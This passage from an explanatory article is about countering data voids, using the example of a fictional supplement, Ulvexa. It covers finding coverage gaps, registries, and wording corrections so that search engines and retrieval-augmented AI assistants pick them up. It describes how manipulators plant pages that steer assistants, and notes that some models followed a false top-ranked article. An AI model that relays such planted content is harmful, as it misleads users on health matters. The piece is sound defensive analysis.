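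Wikipedia is an easier test than the web because none of the articles was an attempt to deceive, and neither side could write new ones during the game. A real manipulator with a language model can keep adding pages. Adding up 1/rank may also be a poor measure of influence on an AI assistant. It gives the tenth page a tenth of the weight of the first, but an assistant may read both in full. A low-ranked correction could therefore be more useful to an assistant than to a person, though some models have followed a false article at the top even when good ones were available.

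### Finding the gaps

Finding the search terms that need pages is a large part of the work in practice, but Mannino and colleagues assume that the mitigator already knows them. *Datavoidant* reports interviews with 22 independent journalists, most of whom worked for underrepresented communities in the United States. Some said they had no good way to find subjects that people were asking about but nobody was covering properly. Others worried that writing about an obscure falsehood would draw attention to it.

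The researchers built a tool that sorts Facebook posts by subject and political leaning and shows where there are few. A different group of 22 journalists tried it in pairs. On average, 72 percent of them found every gap they were asked to find, and all the pairs then wrote a short article. Twenty of the 22 thought the tool saved time, but the study had no comparison group working without it. The tool counts posts on broad subjects such as crime or racism, so it wouldn't find an individual search term like Ulvexa. A subject with few posts also doesn't necessarily have few reliable pages.

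Search companies can use their own search records to find questions that people haven't found good answers to. Google's Question Hub, since discontinued, passed such questions to publishers so that they could write the missing pages. A public list of these questions can also help manipulators, because it shows them where their pages would face little competition. Google could reduce that risk by sharing the most sensitive questions only with organisations such as health agencies and libraries.

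Nobody can write about a name before it exists, so correctors can only shorten the delay before reliable information is published. News organisations often do this when searches surge, as EC and colleagues found, but reporters may never cover a term that a few hundred people look up each month.

Complete lists can help with some names that nobody has anticipated. Denmark's military could deny that it had an F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen because it had a record of its own staff. If a country required supplement makers to register their products, an assistant could look for Ulvexa in the register and report that it wasn't there. The assistant would have to check the register directly, because an ordinary search for "Ulvexa" wouldn't find a register that doesn't contain the name. This works only for things that ought to be on a list, so it wouldn't help with a false explanation of why aircraft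 are red.

### How to word a correction

A correction may have to use the manipulator's words to appear in search results. In Mannino and colleagues' simulation, an article that avoided the search keywords started at a disadvantage. Real search engines handle descriptive phrases more flexibly and can connect "dual-proof login" with pages about two-factor authentication. But "Ulvexa" has no meaning for the engine to match. A general warning about untested supplements is therefore unlikely to appear unless it includes the name or the assistant rewrites the question.

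Repeating the term can also spread it. In every case EC and colleagues studied, some mainstream coverage came before searches peaked. They say coverage might protect people by labelling a falsehood before they meet it elsewhere, or might introduce them to it. They couldn't measure which effect was larger.

However, a health agency can publish a correction without publicising it. If it quietly adds a page about Ulvexa to its website, people who already know the name will find the page when they search. The agency can save press releases for supplements that many parents have started buying. Pages that anyone can edit need more attention. After the Parkland shooting, so many people vandalised Wikipedia's article on crisis actors that the site restricted who could edit it.

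The headline should make sense even if a search engine cuts it short. "Ulvexa: no evidence that it is safe for children" is risky because a narrow screen might show only "Ulvexa" and the next few words. "No safety evidence for Ulvexa" puts the most important words first and still contains the name.

The correction also has to give an answer that a cross-checking system will count. Suppose the health agency's page says only that it has no information about Ulvexa. A model reading that page by itself might reply "I don't know" when asked whether the supplement is safe. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG would both discard that reply, and the seller's page would again supply the only answer counted. The agency would do better to write that nobody has shown Ulvexa to be safe and that parents shouldn't give it to children.
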